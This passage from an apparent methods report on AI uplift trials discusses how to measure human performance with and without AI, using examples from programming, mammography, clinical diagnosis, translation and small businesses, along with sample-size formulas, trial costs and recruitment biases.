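A speed-up calculated this way is a poor measure of how much better the finished work was. Suppose the program originally took 100 minutes to run, and people with Opus 4.6 cut that to 30 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and 28 minutes after eight. People with Fable 5 who reached 28 minutes after 4.4 hours would be 1.8 times as fast, but their program would run only two minutes faster than the Opus 4.6 users' program at that point. If the Opus 4.6 users' program had still taken 60 minutes after 4.4 hours and reached 28 after eight, the speed-up would again be 1.8, but the difference at 4.4 hours would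 be 32 minutes. An evaluator should therefore publish the whole curve of results against human time, which is f(K, L) in the production function's notation. The evaluator should also report computing costs separately, because a limit on human time doesn't stop one model from using far more computing than the other.

METR published the pilot as a research note, which receives less review than its main reports. The speed-up comes from a single task, and the models might compare differently on another. The pilot measures how much more one model helped than the other, not uplift as defined here, so both might have helped a great deal or very little compared with no AI. For a company deciding whether to upgrade, the difference between the models is more useful than uplift.

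Trials with fixed tasks are also limited because they measure only how much faster people do those tasks, and people change what they work on when AI speeds up some of it. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends 38 hours a week on experiments and two hours on charts, and AI makes charts ten times as fast but doesn't affect experiments. Her old week's work now takes 38.2 hours, a speed-up of 1.05 times. If she switches to 30 hours of experiments and ten hours of charts, her new week's work would have taken 130 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3.25 times. The value of her work has probably risen by a factor between these two, depending on how useful the extra charts are.

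### Mammography screening in Sweden

The largest of these trials took place in ordinary medical practice, where AI could improve results, reduce the staff's work or both. Between 2021 and 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI procedure, software first estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk scores.

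Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The table combines them with the number of readings from an earlier report on the same trial.

| | AI procedure | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

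With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. The researchers counted readings but did not time them, so the reduction in hours could be somewhat different if radiologists spent longer on scans when they were the only reader.

The most important outcome was cancer that appeared between screenings, because this includes fast-growing tumours that the radiologists had missed. These cancers were 12% less common with the AI procedure, with a 95% interval from 35% less common to 18% more common. The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI procedure was not substantially worse, meaning that it did not increase these cancers by 20% or more. The trial showed this, but it did not establish that the AI procedure reduced them.

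The improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Most of the difference of 65 was probably due to cancers in the other group that doctors had not found by the time the researchers stopped counting. Finding a dangerous tumour early may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have harmed her leads to needless treatment. Longer follow-up can help show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

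The trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't be used to calculate synergy. It also added the software and removed the second reader from most scans at the same time, so it can't show how much the software would help if two radiologists still read every scan. But a clinic choosing between the two procedures doesn't need to separate those effects, and a clinic short of radiologists could have good reason to switch even if the AI procedure found no more cancers than the old one.

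## Whether the team beats its better member

Single experiments disagree about synergy, so researchers have pooled the results of many. Campero, Vaccaro, Malone and colleagues (2022), in *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems*, proposed dividing the team's average score by the average of whichever member does better alone:

ρ = T / max(H, A)

A ratio above 1 means positive synergy. If the AI is the better member and scores 90 alone, but the team scores 80, the ratio is 0.89. Ratios work well for speed or cost, but they can make large improvements near the top of a scale look small. If the better member is right 98% of the time and the team 99%, the ratio is only 1.01, although the team makes half as many mistakes. The supplement, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, therefore also compares odds, which would give a ratio of about 2 here.

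The researchers applied the test to 79 results from 25 papers published in 2021. The average ratio was 0.96, the highest was 1.36, and only 38% of the results were above 1. When people who work in the field were asked to guess these figures, their median answers were 1.2, 2.0 and 50%. The average is rough because every result counted equally, however small the experiment, and the six highest ratios all came from one paper.

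In one experiment, 100 programmers wrote code for web pages, and using GPT-3 made them 27% faster. Fifty people who could not program did about as well with GPT-3 as the programmers did, at lower cost. Neither the non-programmers nor GPT-3 could have done the task alone, so the better solo score would be zero and the ratio of the team's score to it could not be calculated.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

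In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It grew out of a manuscript about the ratio test that the journal had turned down in May 2023, according to its *Peer Review Information*. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for the person, the AI and the team. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons among them.

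The researchers divided each difference by the standard deviation of the scores to put accuracy, quality and other measures on one scale. On this scale, average uplift was 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), and average synergy was negative.

| | Average synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
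| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, people would gain almost 10 points from the AI, but the team would score about 3.5 points lower than its better member would alone.

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes insight with routine filling-in, and that the person and the AI can divide these between them. In most of the decision experiments, both solved the whole problem and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned the person and the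 AI separate parts of the job in advance, too few to show whether this helps.

Results differed most by whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. When the AI was stronger, teams outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.74 (uplift) but did worse than the AI alone, with an average synergy of −0.54. The AI's lead over people was therefore roughly 1.28, and teams closed a little under 60% of that gap. When the person was stronger, any useful help from the AI was enough for positive synergy.

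The method is slightly unfair to teams because it compares them with the higher of two uncertain scores. Suppose the person and the AI would both average 70 in the long run, and each measured average has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two will be about 71.7 on average, so a team that would also average 70 will seem 1.7 points worse. This bias is small when the AI is far ahead, so it can't explain the large losses in the last row of the table.

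### An update for generative AI

Most of those experiments used AI systems that newer ones have long surpassed, and few involved generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built AI agents that find new experiments involving generative AI, extract the numbers and update the averages. By October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers. Average uplift was 0.53 and average synergy was −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the update doesn't show that teams have fallen further behind.

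Most researchers still don't test the AI alone. The synergy figure depends entirely on the 171 of 1,955 comparisons that include such a test. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. Synergy was higher where people and AI divided the work, but the researchers examined many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they present this result as an idea for future experiments. The agents also accept only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the averages are probably a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

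### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known case of a model outscoring its users comes from medicine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times.

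*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 other doctors and a redesigned version of GPT-4. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticized both views. Some doctors saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

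| | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% | +2 | −16 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (means) | 75% | 87% | 85% | +10 | −2 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second (means) | 75% | 87% | 82% | +7 | −5 |

The uplift in the first trial could easily be chance, since its interval ran from −4 to +8. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because blank answers earned nothing and a doctor with six cases and one hour may leave some blank, while a model can easily fill in every box. The researchers had also refined the prompt for GPT-4 working alone, whereas the doctors wrote their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not measure why the doctors lost the model's advantage, so the proposed explanations are untested.

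The second trial suggests that the way doctors used the AI caused much of the problem, since doctors alone and the AI alone scored about the same as before. But the two trials took place a year apart with different people. In the first, 16% of the doctors used language models at least weekly, compared with 39% in the second. A member of the research team also showed the second group how to paste in the whole case.

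Other clinical evidence is limited. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in five cases. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than those without it, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies to pool. In the two that used similar overall scores, AI added about 5 points on average, but they would expect a new study to show anything from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain.

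### How teams lose right answers

A person who receives advice can go wrong by accepting bad advice (over-reliance) or rejecting good advice (under-reliance). To measure both, an experimenter has to record what the person thought before seeing the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 doctors and multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered, saw the AI's answer with its sources, and could then change the first answer. The paper's counts imply this breakdown:

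| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The doctors were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time with the AI, an uplift of about 12 points. The AI's accuracy alone works out to 87.5%, so the team did about 5 points worse than the AI alone, a synergy of about −5.

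Doctors gave in to wrong advice in 17 of 48 cases and resisted right advice in 61 of 171. Both rates are about 35%, but under-reliance lost more than three times as many right answers as over-reliance because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. Warning users not to trust the AI could therefore have made these teams worse.

The general rule is simple if the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Let *b* be the share of cases in which only the person is right at first, and *k* the fraction of those right answers that the person keeps. Let *c* be the share in which only the AI is right, and *m* the fraction of that advice that the person accepts. Then:

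T − H = *cm* − *b*(1 − *k*)

T − A = *bk* − *c*(1 − *m*)

The second line equals synergy when the AI is the stronger partner. Even a user who judged advice perfectly could raise the AI's score by at most *b*, which was 6.5 points in this study. To match the AI, the doctors would have had to accept about 85% of its correct advice instead of 64%, if nothing else changed. With a better model, *b* is smaller and *c* is larger, so users have to judge its advice more accurately to avoid lowering its score.

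The sources did not reliably help doctors judge whether the AI was right. When it was right, doctors who thought a source supported the AI's answer took its advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% for those who didn't. When the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These counts are small, and some doctors may have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

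The AI can also defer to the person, and if it repeats their answer, it is unlikely to correct their mistakes. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to assess each case independently, but in the group where doctors went first, it could see their answers. In a sample of those cases, it listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it went first, it listed all three of the diagnoses a doctor had reached alone only 3% of the time.

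Checking advice also takes time, which Bansal and colleagues include in their model as effort. Suppose a doctor needs nine minutes to solve a case and six to check the AI's answer. If she rejects one answer in three and solves those cases herself, she spends 6 + 9/3 = 9 minutes per case and saves nothing. Checking for only one minute would save her five minutes per case, but she would probably miss more of the AI's mistakes. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case and doctors without it took 565, a difference that could be due to chance.

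### Whether people still add value

Some of this evidence suggests that people are ceasing to add value. Teams lose most when the AI is stronger, and the AI is now stronger at more tasks. For example, Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) covers a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right on 67% of emergency cases and doctors on 55%. People also seem to have stopped adding value to chess teams, and the people in Merali's trial produced no better work with better models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people and AI may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same literature and assumptions. In that case, *b* would be small even where people are quite accurate.

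The other reading is that people still have something to add, but poor interfaces, too little training and badly chosen tasks waste it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants in most of the experiments got no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Synergy was positive where people received both feedback and explanations, and negative where they received explanations alone. This comparison across studies is tentative, but an experimenter could easily test it.

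There is also direct evidence that doctors know things models miss. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses on more than 2,100 written cases. The diagnoses of doctors and AI systems were combined without any doctor having to decide whether to trust the AI. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group alone, because the two groups made different mistakes.

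Another result that seems to favour the team is weaker evidence. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reports that ChatBench's participants did better with GPT-4o than GPT-4o did alone, but it puts the model's solo accuracy at only 71%. When GPT-4o could reply at length, it beat the teams on its own in four of the five subjects.

Both readings could be partly right. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired a chess program that plays like a person with a much stronger one. With a good way to choose between their moves, the pair could have played better than the stronger program alone, but learning when to prefer the weaker program's move became harder as the gap in strength grew.

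To separate the two explanations, researchers could collect doctors' unaided answers and a current model's answers to several hundred cases, use half the cases to find the best statistical rule for combining them, and test the rule on the other half. Just counting the cases that only the doctors got right could overstate what they add, since someone guessing among four options will sometimes be right when the AI is wrong. If the rule did no better than the AI alone, the doctors' answers would add little to the AI's, and a better interface for choosing between answers would not help. If the rule beat the AI but doctors using the AI did not, the problem would be how they worked together. Researchers could then randomly assign doctors to different interfaces or training, keep the model the same, and see whether any group outscored the model alone.

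The trial by Everett and colleagues comes closest so far. Its redesign seems to have removed most of the loss, which favours the second reading, but neither group of doctors scored above the AI.

Even a clear result on written cases would cover only part of what doctors do. As Goh and colleagues note, doctors had already selected and summarized the information in the study's cases, so GPT-4 alone was building on human work. A trial that began with the patient would also test who asks the right questions and notices the important symptoms.

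## Which people to measure

The reference human is the kind of person whose performance an evaluator measures with and without AI. An AI that helps a trainee may only hinder a specialist, so an uplift figure depends on both the model and the people who used it. Choosing a different reference human can change which model scores higher.

Write u(s) for the average uplift of people at skill level s, and p(s) for the share of the population at that level. The average uplift is then:

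U = Σ p(s) × u(s)

In this invented example, model A helps novices a great deal but slightly hinders experts, while model B helps everyone equally.

| | Novices | Experts | Average, half experts | Average, 70% experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +20 | −2 | +9 | +4.6 |
| Model B | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |

If 70% of users are experts, A's average is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−2) = 4.6. The models tie when about 55% of users are experts. Accurate trials at a training college and in a senior department could therefore rank the models in opposite orders.

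If an evaluator publishes u(s) for each group, readers can work out the average for their own staff. They can also see, as they couldn't from the averages alone, that they could give A to the novices and B to the experts. That would produce an average uplift of 14 in the even mix and 11.6 with 70% experts, more than either model would produce if everyone used it.

### Who gains most

Before the trial with consultants and managers, Merali ran one with 300 professional translators. Merali first measured their skill by having each translate a short text without AI, from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They then translated five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Access to a model cut the average time per text from 601 to 414 seconds, and the average grade rose slightly.

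Merali divided the translators at the median time for the first text. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time by 21.1% for the slower half and 4.9% for the faster half. Merali summarizes this as gains four times larger for lower-skilled workers, but "skill" here means speed, so a slow but careful translator counts as low-skilled. The figure also refers to the gain from a better model, not from having AI at all. It is imprecise because the faster half saved about 21 seconds per tenfold increase, with a standard error of 20, so their true saving could be nothing or nearly three times as large. The evidence that the two halves differed is stronger, since the difference was 69 seconds with a standard error of 29.

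Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar pattern among customer support agents whose software suggested replies. According to *The AI Pyramid* (2026), the agents became 15% more productive on average, and novices 30%. Novices may have gained more because the software passed on habits that experienced agents already had. A call centre with a larger share of novices would probably gain more than 15%. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) lists several other studies in which less skilled people gained more.

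A trial with small-business owners in Kenya found the opposite. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 322 of 640 owners an assistant built on GPT-4, which they could consult through WhatsApp. They detected no average effect on revenue and profit, but owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, and those above it may have done over 15% better. The evidence of harm (p = 0.02) is stronger than the evidence of benefit (p = 0.09), after a correction for testing several effects.

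The weaker and stronger halves asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Otis and colleagues found that weaker performers were especially likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Stronger performers found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

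The difference between the tasks may explain the opposite results. A translator can judge a draft by reading it, and a usable draft saves slow translators the most time. The assistant in Kenya offered three to five suggestions for each question, and an owner might need months to learn whether one had worked. If half of all suggestions would raise profit by 10% and half would lower it by 10%, an owner who picks a good one 80% of the time gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6% on average, while one who picks a good one 40% of the time loses 2%. If every suggestion were good, poor judgment would do no harm, and the weaker owner might gain more because the stronger one would already have had some of the ideas.

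On this account, AI narrows differences when it supplies the skill a task needs, and widens them when the user has to supply the judgment. Otis and colleagues propose much the same explanation, which is plausible but untested because past profits also reflect luck and money. Owners with more cash may have been able to afford better changes. The scale also matters, because strong performers have little room to improve on a test that ends at 100, while profit has no maximum.

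### Skill at using AI

People who are equally good at a task may differ in how well they use AI for it. If so, uplift is a function u(s, a) of skill at the task, s, and skill at using AI, a.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* estimates the ability of 667 people in the ChatBench data, both alone and with AI. The correlation between the two was 0.34, or 0.64 among those who had answered more questions alone. The best solo performers tended to do well with AI, but the rankings changed considerably. The paper reports that AI shrank the gap between people by 59%, as measured by variance, which is calculated from squared differences. The standard deviation, which is closer to what most people mean by a gap, fell by about 35%.

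In these estimates, an advantage in solo ability was worth roughly half as much with AI as without it, while skill with AI was worth more on questions that the AI usually got right. A better model could therefore make expertise matter less and skill with AI matter more.

People who did well with AI tended to write prompts that took account of the information the model had. This habit predicted their results with AI but not their results when working alone. It may not have caused the better results, since a clear prompt gets a better reply whatever its writer was thinking.

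Skill with AI is hard to measure by asking people about it. Merali's translators rated their own ability with AI translation tools at 4.18 out of 5 on average, which is too close to the maximum to distinguish them well. In Kenya, the assistant's effect did not differ detectably between owners who used ChatGPT at least once a week and those who used it less. Evaluators could measure skill more directly by having everyone do some tasks alone and some with the same older model before the trial begins. Each person would need to do a fair number of tasks. Most people in the ChatBench data answered only three questions alone, which is too few to rank individuals reliably.

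*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring participants' expertise and skill with AI in advance, then randomizing within groups of similar people. If eight of 20 participants use AI every day, the evaluator would put four in each condition, whereas a coin toss might put six in one. According to the same paper, testing whether uplift differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing for uplift overall. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most studies of hands-on laboratory work will use college students who already know AI systems, so they will cover only a narrow range of expertise and AI skill.

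Random assignment prevents people's skill with AI from distorting a comparison within a trial, but not a comparison between trials. If uplift was +5 in a 2024 trial and +12 in a 2026 trial, models may have improved, or people may have become better at using them. Including the 2024 model in the later trial would help separate these explanations. A comparison of two current models has a similar problem if participants already use one of them at work.

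### Whether to train participants

An evaluator can reduce differences in skill with AI by training everyone first. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts who had run uplift studies. Many said participants used the AI less than the researchers had expected. Some participants, for instance, may not realize that they can upload a photograph of an experiment and ask what went wrong. Others relied on the AI too much and neglected the internet, which they could also use. Either habit can lower the measured uplift.

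Training only the AI group can inflate the measured uplift, because the lessons may also teach those participants something about the subject. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both groups in AI, even though the control group won't use it during the test.

Training also changes what the result means. A company that wants to know what its staff will gain should give participants only the training that staff would receive. Most of the interviewees wanted tests of the most a model could do to use participants who had been trained or already knew the tools. With enough participants, an evaluator could also randomize who gets training. If untrained people gained 6 points from the AI and trained people gained 15, a company might benefit more from buying a training course than from buying a newer model.

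### Learning over several sessions

Most experiments end before people have had much chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, October 2026) found that the typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis had one session and no practice, and that the median number of tasks was 30. Of the ten studies that gave participants feedback on their answers, only three tracked how people's use of the AI changed.

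Thirty tasks may be too few for a user to learn when an AI goes wrong. The user will see about three mistakes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and probably one or none if it is wrong 2% of the time. As models improve, people may need longer to discover where the remaining errors are.

On the meta-analysis's scale, the paper's estimates of synergy were +0.30 with both feedback and explanations and −0.31 with explanations alone. The first estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and has an interval from −0.18 to +0.48. According to the press release, idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), it is also unclear how far the findings apply to language models.

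Testing the same people several times would show whether they improve. Suppose uplift with one model is +2, +5, +8 and +9 over four weekly sessions, while another model gives +7 every time. The second model gives more uplift in the first session and on average (7 compared with 6), but someone who will use the tool every day should probably choose the first model. The control group has to attend all four sessions too, because people also get better at a task by practising it without AI.

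The feedback participants get should resemble what they get at work. A programmer often finds out within minutes whether code runs, but a radiologist may not learn for a year or more that she missed a tumour. If researchers told her the right answer after every scan, she would learn when to trust the AI much faster than she could in a clinic.

### What the control group may use

A control group with no tools shows how much the AI adds to unaided ability. This is useful for studying the person, but users seldom have to choose between the AI and no tools at all, so giving the control group a search engine is often more realistic.

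A control group with internet access is hard to keep free of AI, because many search engines now show AI-written answers. McCaslin and colleagues describe evaluators who restrict the control group to something like the online resources of 2023, which may mean blocking particular sites. Participants can also use a chatbot at home after the session. If an AI adds 20 points and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it with the same benefit, the measured uplift will be 15.

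Sometimes the best control is whatever help people would normally get. In the Kenyan trial, the control group received business guides written for small firms in developing countries and regular reminders to use them. This made it less likely that any difference between the groups came only from being offered help. Only one owner mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business, so the guides probably did little.

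When a trial compares a new model with an older one, as in METR's pilot, its result can be added to an earlier result for the older model. If the old model adds 15 points over a search engine, and the new one adds 4 over the old, the new one should add about 19 over the search engine. The sum is reliable only if both trials used similar people and tasks.

A study can also compare working with AI to working with another person. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues randomly assigned professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. The final version covers 791 people, who spent a full working day on real problems from their own units. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it.

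This design allows several comparisons. Suppose lone workers score 50, pairs score 60, lone workers with AI score 60 and pairs with AI score 66. The AI's uplift is 10 points for a lone worker and 6 for a pair. A lone worker with AI also matches a pair without it, so the company gets the same quality from half as many people. A one-day experiment can't show whether that would last, since colleagues also train each other and notice problems that nobody assigned them to look for.

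### Choosing people and controls for a purpose

The right combination depends on what the evaluator will use the result for.

| Purpose | People | Training with AI | Control condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical benefit | The mix of people expected to use the AI | What users would normally get | What they would otherwise use |
| Worst-case risk | Each group that might cause harm, tested separately | Enough to use the AI well | Search without AI answers |
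| Comparing models | The same mix for every model | Equal practice with each model | A fixed older model |

An evaluator who wants to know the typical benefit should use the average U, but an average can hide the group that matters most for worst-case risk. Model A's average of +4.6, for example, would hide its +20 for novices. McCaslin and colleagues note that organizations may test their own employees or people with security clearances for convenience. They may know more about the technology or the science than many people who would misuse it, so their uplift could be a poor guide to that risk.

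The group with the largest uplift is not always the most dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even their modest gains could matter more. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user and level of expertise.

For example, suppose a project has five independent stages, all of which must succeed. AI raises a novice's chance of success at each stage from 20% to 40%, and a skilled group's from 80% to 85%. The novice's chance of finishing rises from 0.03% to about 1%, while the skilled group's rises from about 33% to 44%. The novice gains four times as many percentage points at each stage, but the skilled group gains almost 12 times as many in its chance of finishing. Novices could still add more to the total risk if they made more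 than about 12 attempts for every attempt by a skilled group. An evaluator therefore needs an estimate of how many people of each kind would try, which an uplift trial cannot measure.

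## Cost, sample size and recruitment

An evaluator who wants separate results for novices and experts, or for each of several models, needs enough people in every group to tell a real difference from chance. For a trial that compares the averages of two equal groups, each group needs approximately this many people:

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² / d²

Here d is the difference the evaluator wants to detect, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 15 points, a difference of 4.5 points gives d = 0.3. The term z_a controls the probability of finding a difference when none exists, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold. The term z_b controls the statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference of size d if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

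The formula comes from the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is √(2/n) in the same units as d. A result passes the 5% threshold if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates would fall below the threshold. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of estimates would pass. Setting d = (1.96 + 0.84)√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

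The table assumes that each person works for four hours at $150 an hour, the rate METR paid programmers in its first trial.

| Difference to detect | d | People per group | Cost of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average uplift in the 2024 meta-analysis | 0.64 | 38 | $46,000 |
| A modest uplift | 0.3 | 174 | $209,000 |
| Two similar models | 0.1 | 1,570 | $1.9 million |

Because the formula squares d, detecting a difference a third as large takes nine times as many people. A company can therefore find out fairly cheaply whether an AI helps its staff a lot, but few could afford to rank ten similar models this way.

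### Testing the same people twice

Testing each person under both conditions, as radiology researchers do, removes much of the variation between people. The total number needed is then:

N = 2(1 − ρ)(z_a + z_b)² / d²

The correlation ρ measures how closely people's scores in the two conditions are related. If ρ is 0.5, comparing two similar models takes 785 people instead of 3,140. That is a quarter as many people, but each attends twice, so the cost halves to about $940,000. If ρ is 0.8, the comparison takes only 314 people and costs about $380,000.

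The drawback is carry-over, which happens when the first session changes how people do in the second. Suppose half the participants start with AI and half without. An unaided first session improves the second score by g₀ points, and a first session with AI improves it by g₁. The measured uplift then exceeds the true uplift by (g₀ − g₁)/2. If the true uplift is 10 points, g₀ is 4 and g₁ is 1, the measured uplift will be 11.5. If people learn more from working with the AI than from working alone, the measured uplift will be too low.

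Programmers may well learn less when they use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned something new with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. This carry-over effect may be smaller for work that people already know well.

An evaluator can check for carry-over by analysing only the first sessions, which nothing earlier could have affected, but that analysis needs as many people as an ordinary trial. A safer way to reduce the number of participants is to test everyone without AI before assigning them to groups, then adjust the results for their scores. If those scores correlate at 0.7 with results in the trial, the number needed falls by 0.7², or about half, from 1,570 per group to about 800. Anything people learn from the first test affects both groups equally on average.

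### What trials have cost

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running studies of how much language models help people. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 people split evenly into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so companies' own trials may be quite different.

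The best record of costs comes from a trial of laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, with either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models. According to METR (2026), the study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $80 per scheduled hour, including staff and materials.

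In the same post, METR argues that a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run a large study, is a bigger barrier than money. The post compares the trial's cost with two biology benchmarks that cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Benchmarks are cheaper to reuse on new models, but METR notes that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so a benchmark's cost per year of useful life is closer to a trial's.

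Other researchers do find money a problem. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that the main barriers to studying people were time, funding and access to participants. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive.

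METR also notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is easy once people have signed up. This is true if participants can choose among the models, as they could in the biology trial, but then the results don't show which model helped. To compare models, the evaluator must give each one its own participants or its own sessions.

An expensive trial can still have too little statistical power if the evaluator misjudges the difficulty of the task. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core set of tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an AI that doubled the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against an effect of that size. A larger pilot might have revealed the problem before the researchers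 set the number of participants.

### When people refuse to work without AI

Recruitment becomes harder when people rely on the tool that the trial may take away. METR (2026) described this problem in a February post about its second trial with programmers, which had 57 participants and more than 800 tasks. The trial paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first. METR's raw estimates were time savings of 18% for returning programmers and 4% for new ones, but both intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

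Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Those who expect AI to help them most have the most reason to refuse, so their absence probably makes the measured average saving too small. Suppose AI saves 70 programmers 10% of their time and another 30 50% of theirs. The average saving is 22%. If 20 of the 30 refuse, the average among the remaining 80 programmers is 15%.

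Between 30% and 50% of the programmers who did join told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were often the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so leaving them out also makes the time saving look too small. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of these. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the remaining tasks made work without AI look faster than it was.

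METR believes that the lower pay increased refusals, which would again make the trial understate the benefit. The lower pay may also have attracted people with more free time or less demanding work, which could have biased the result in either direction. The change in pay makes it harder to attribute differences between the two trials to better AI.

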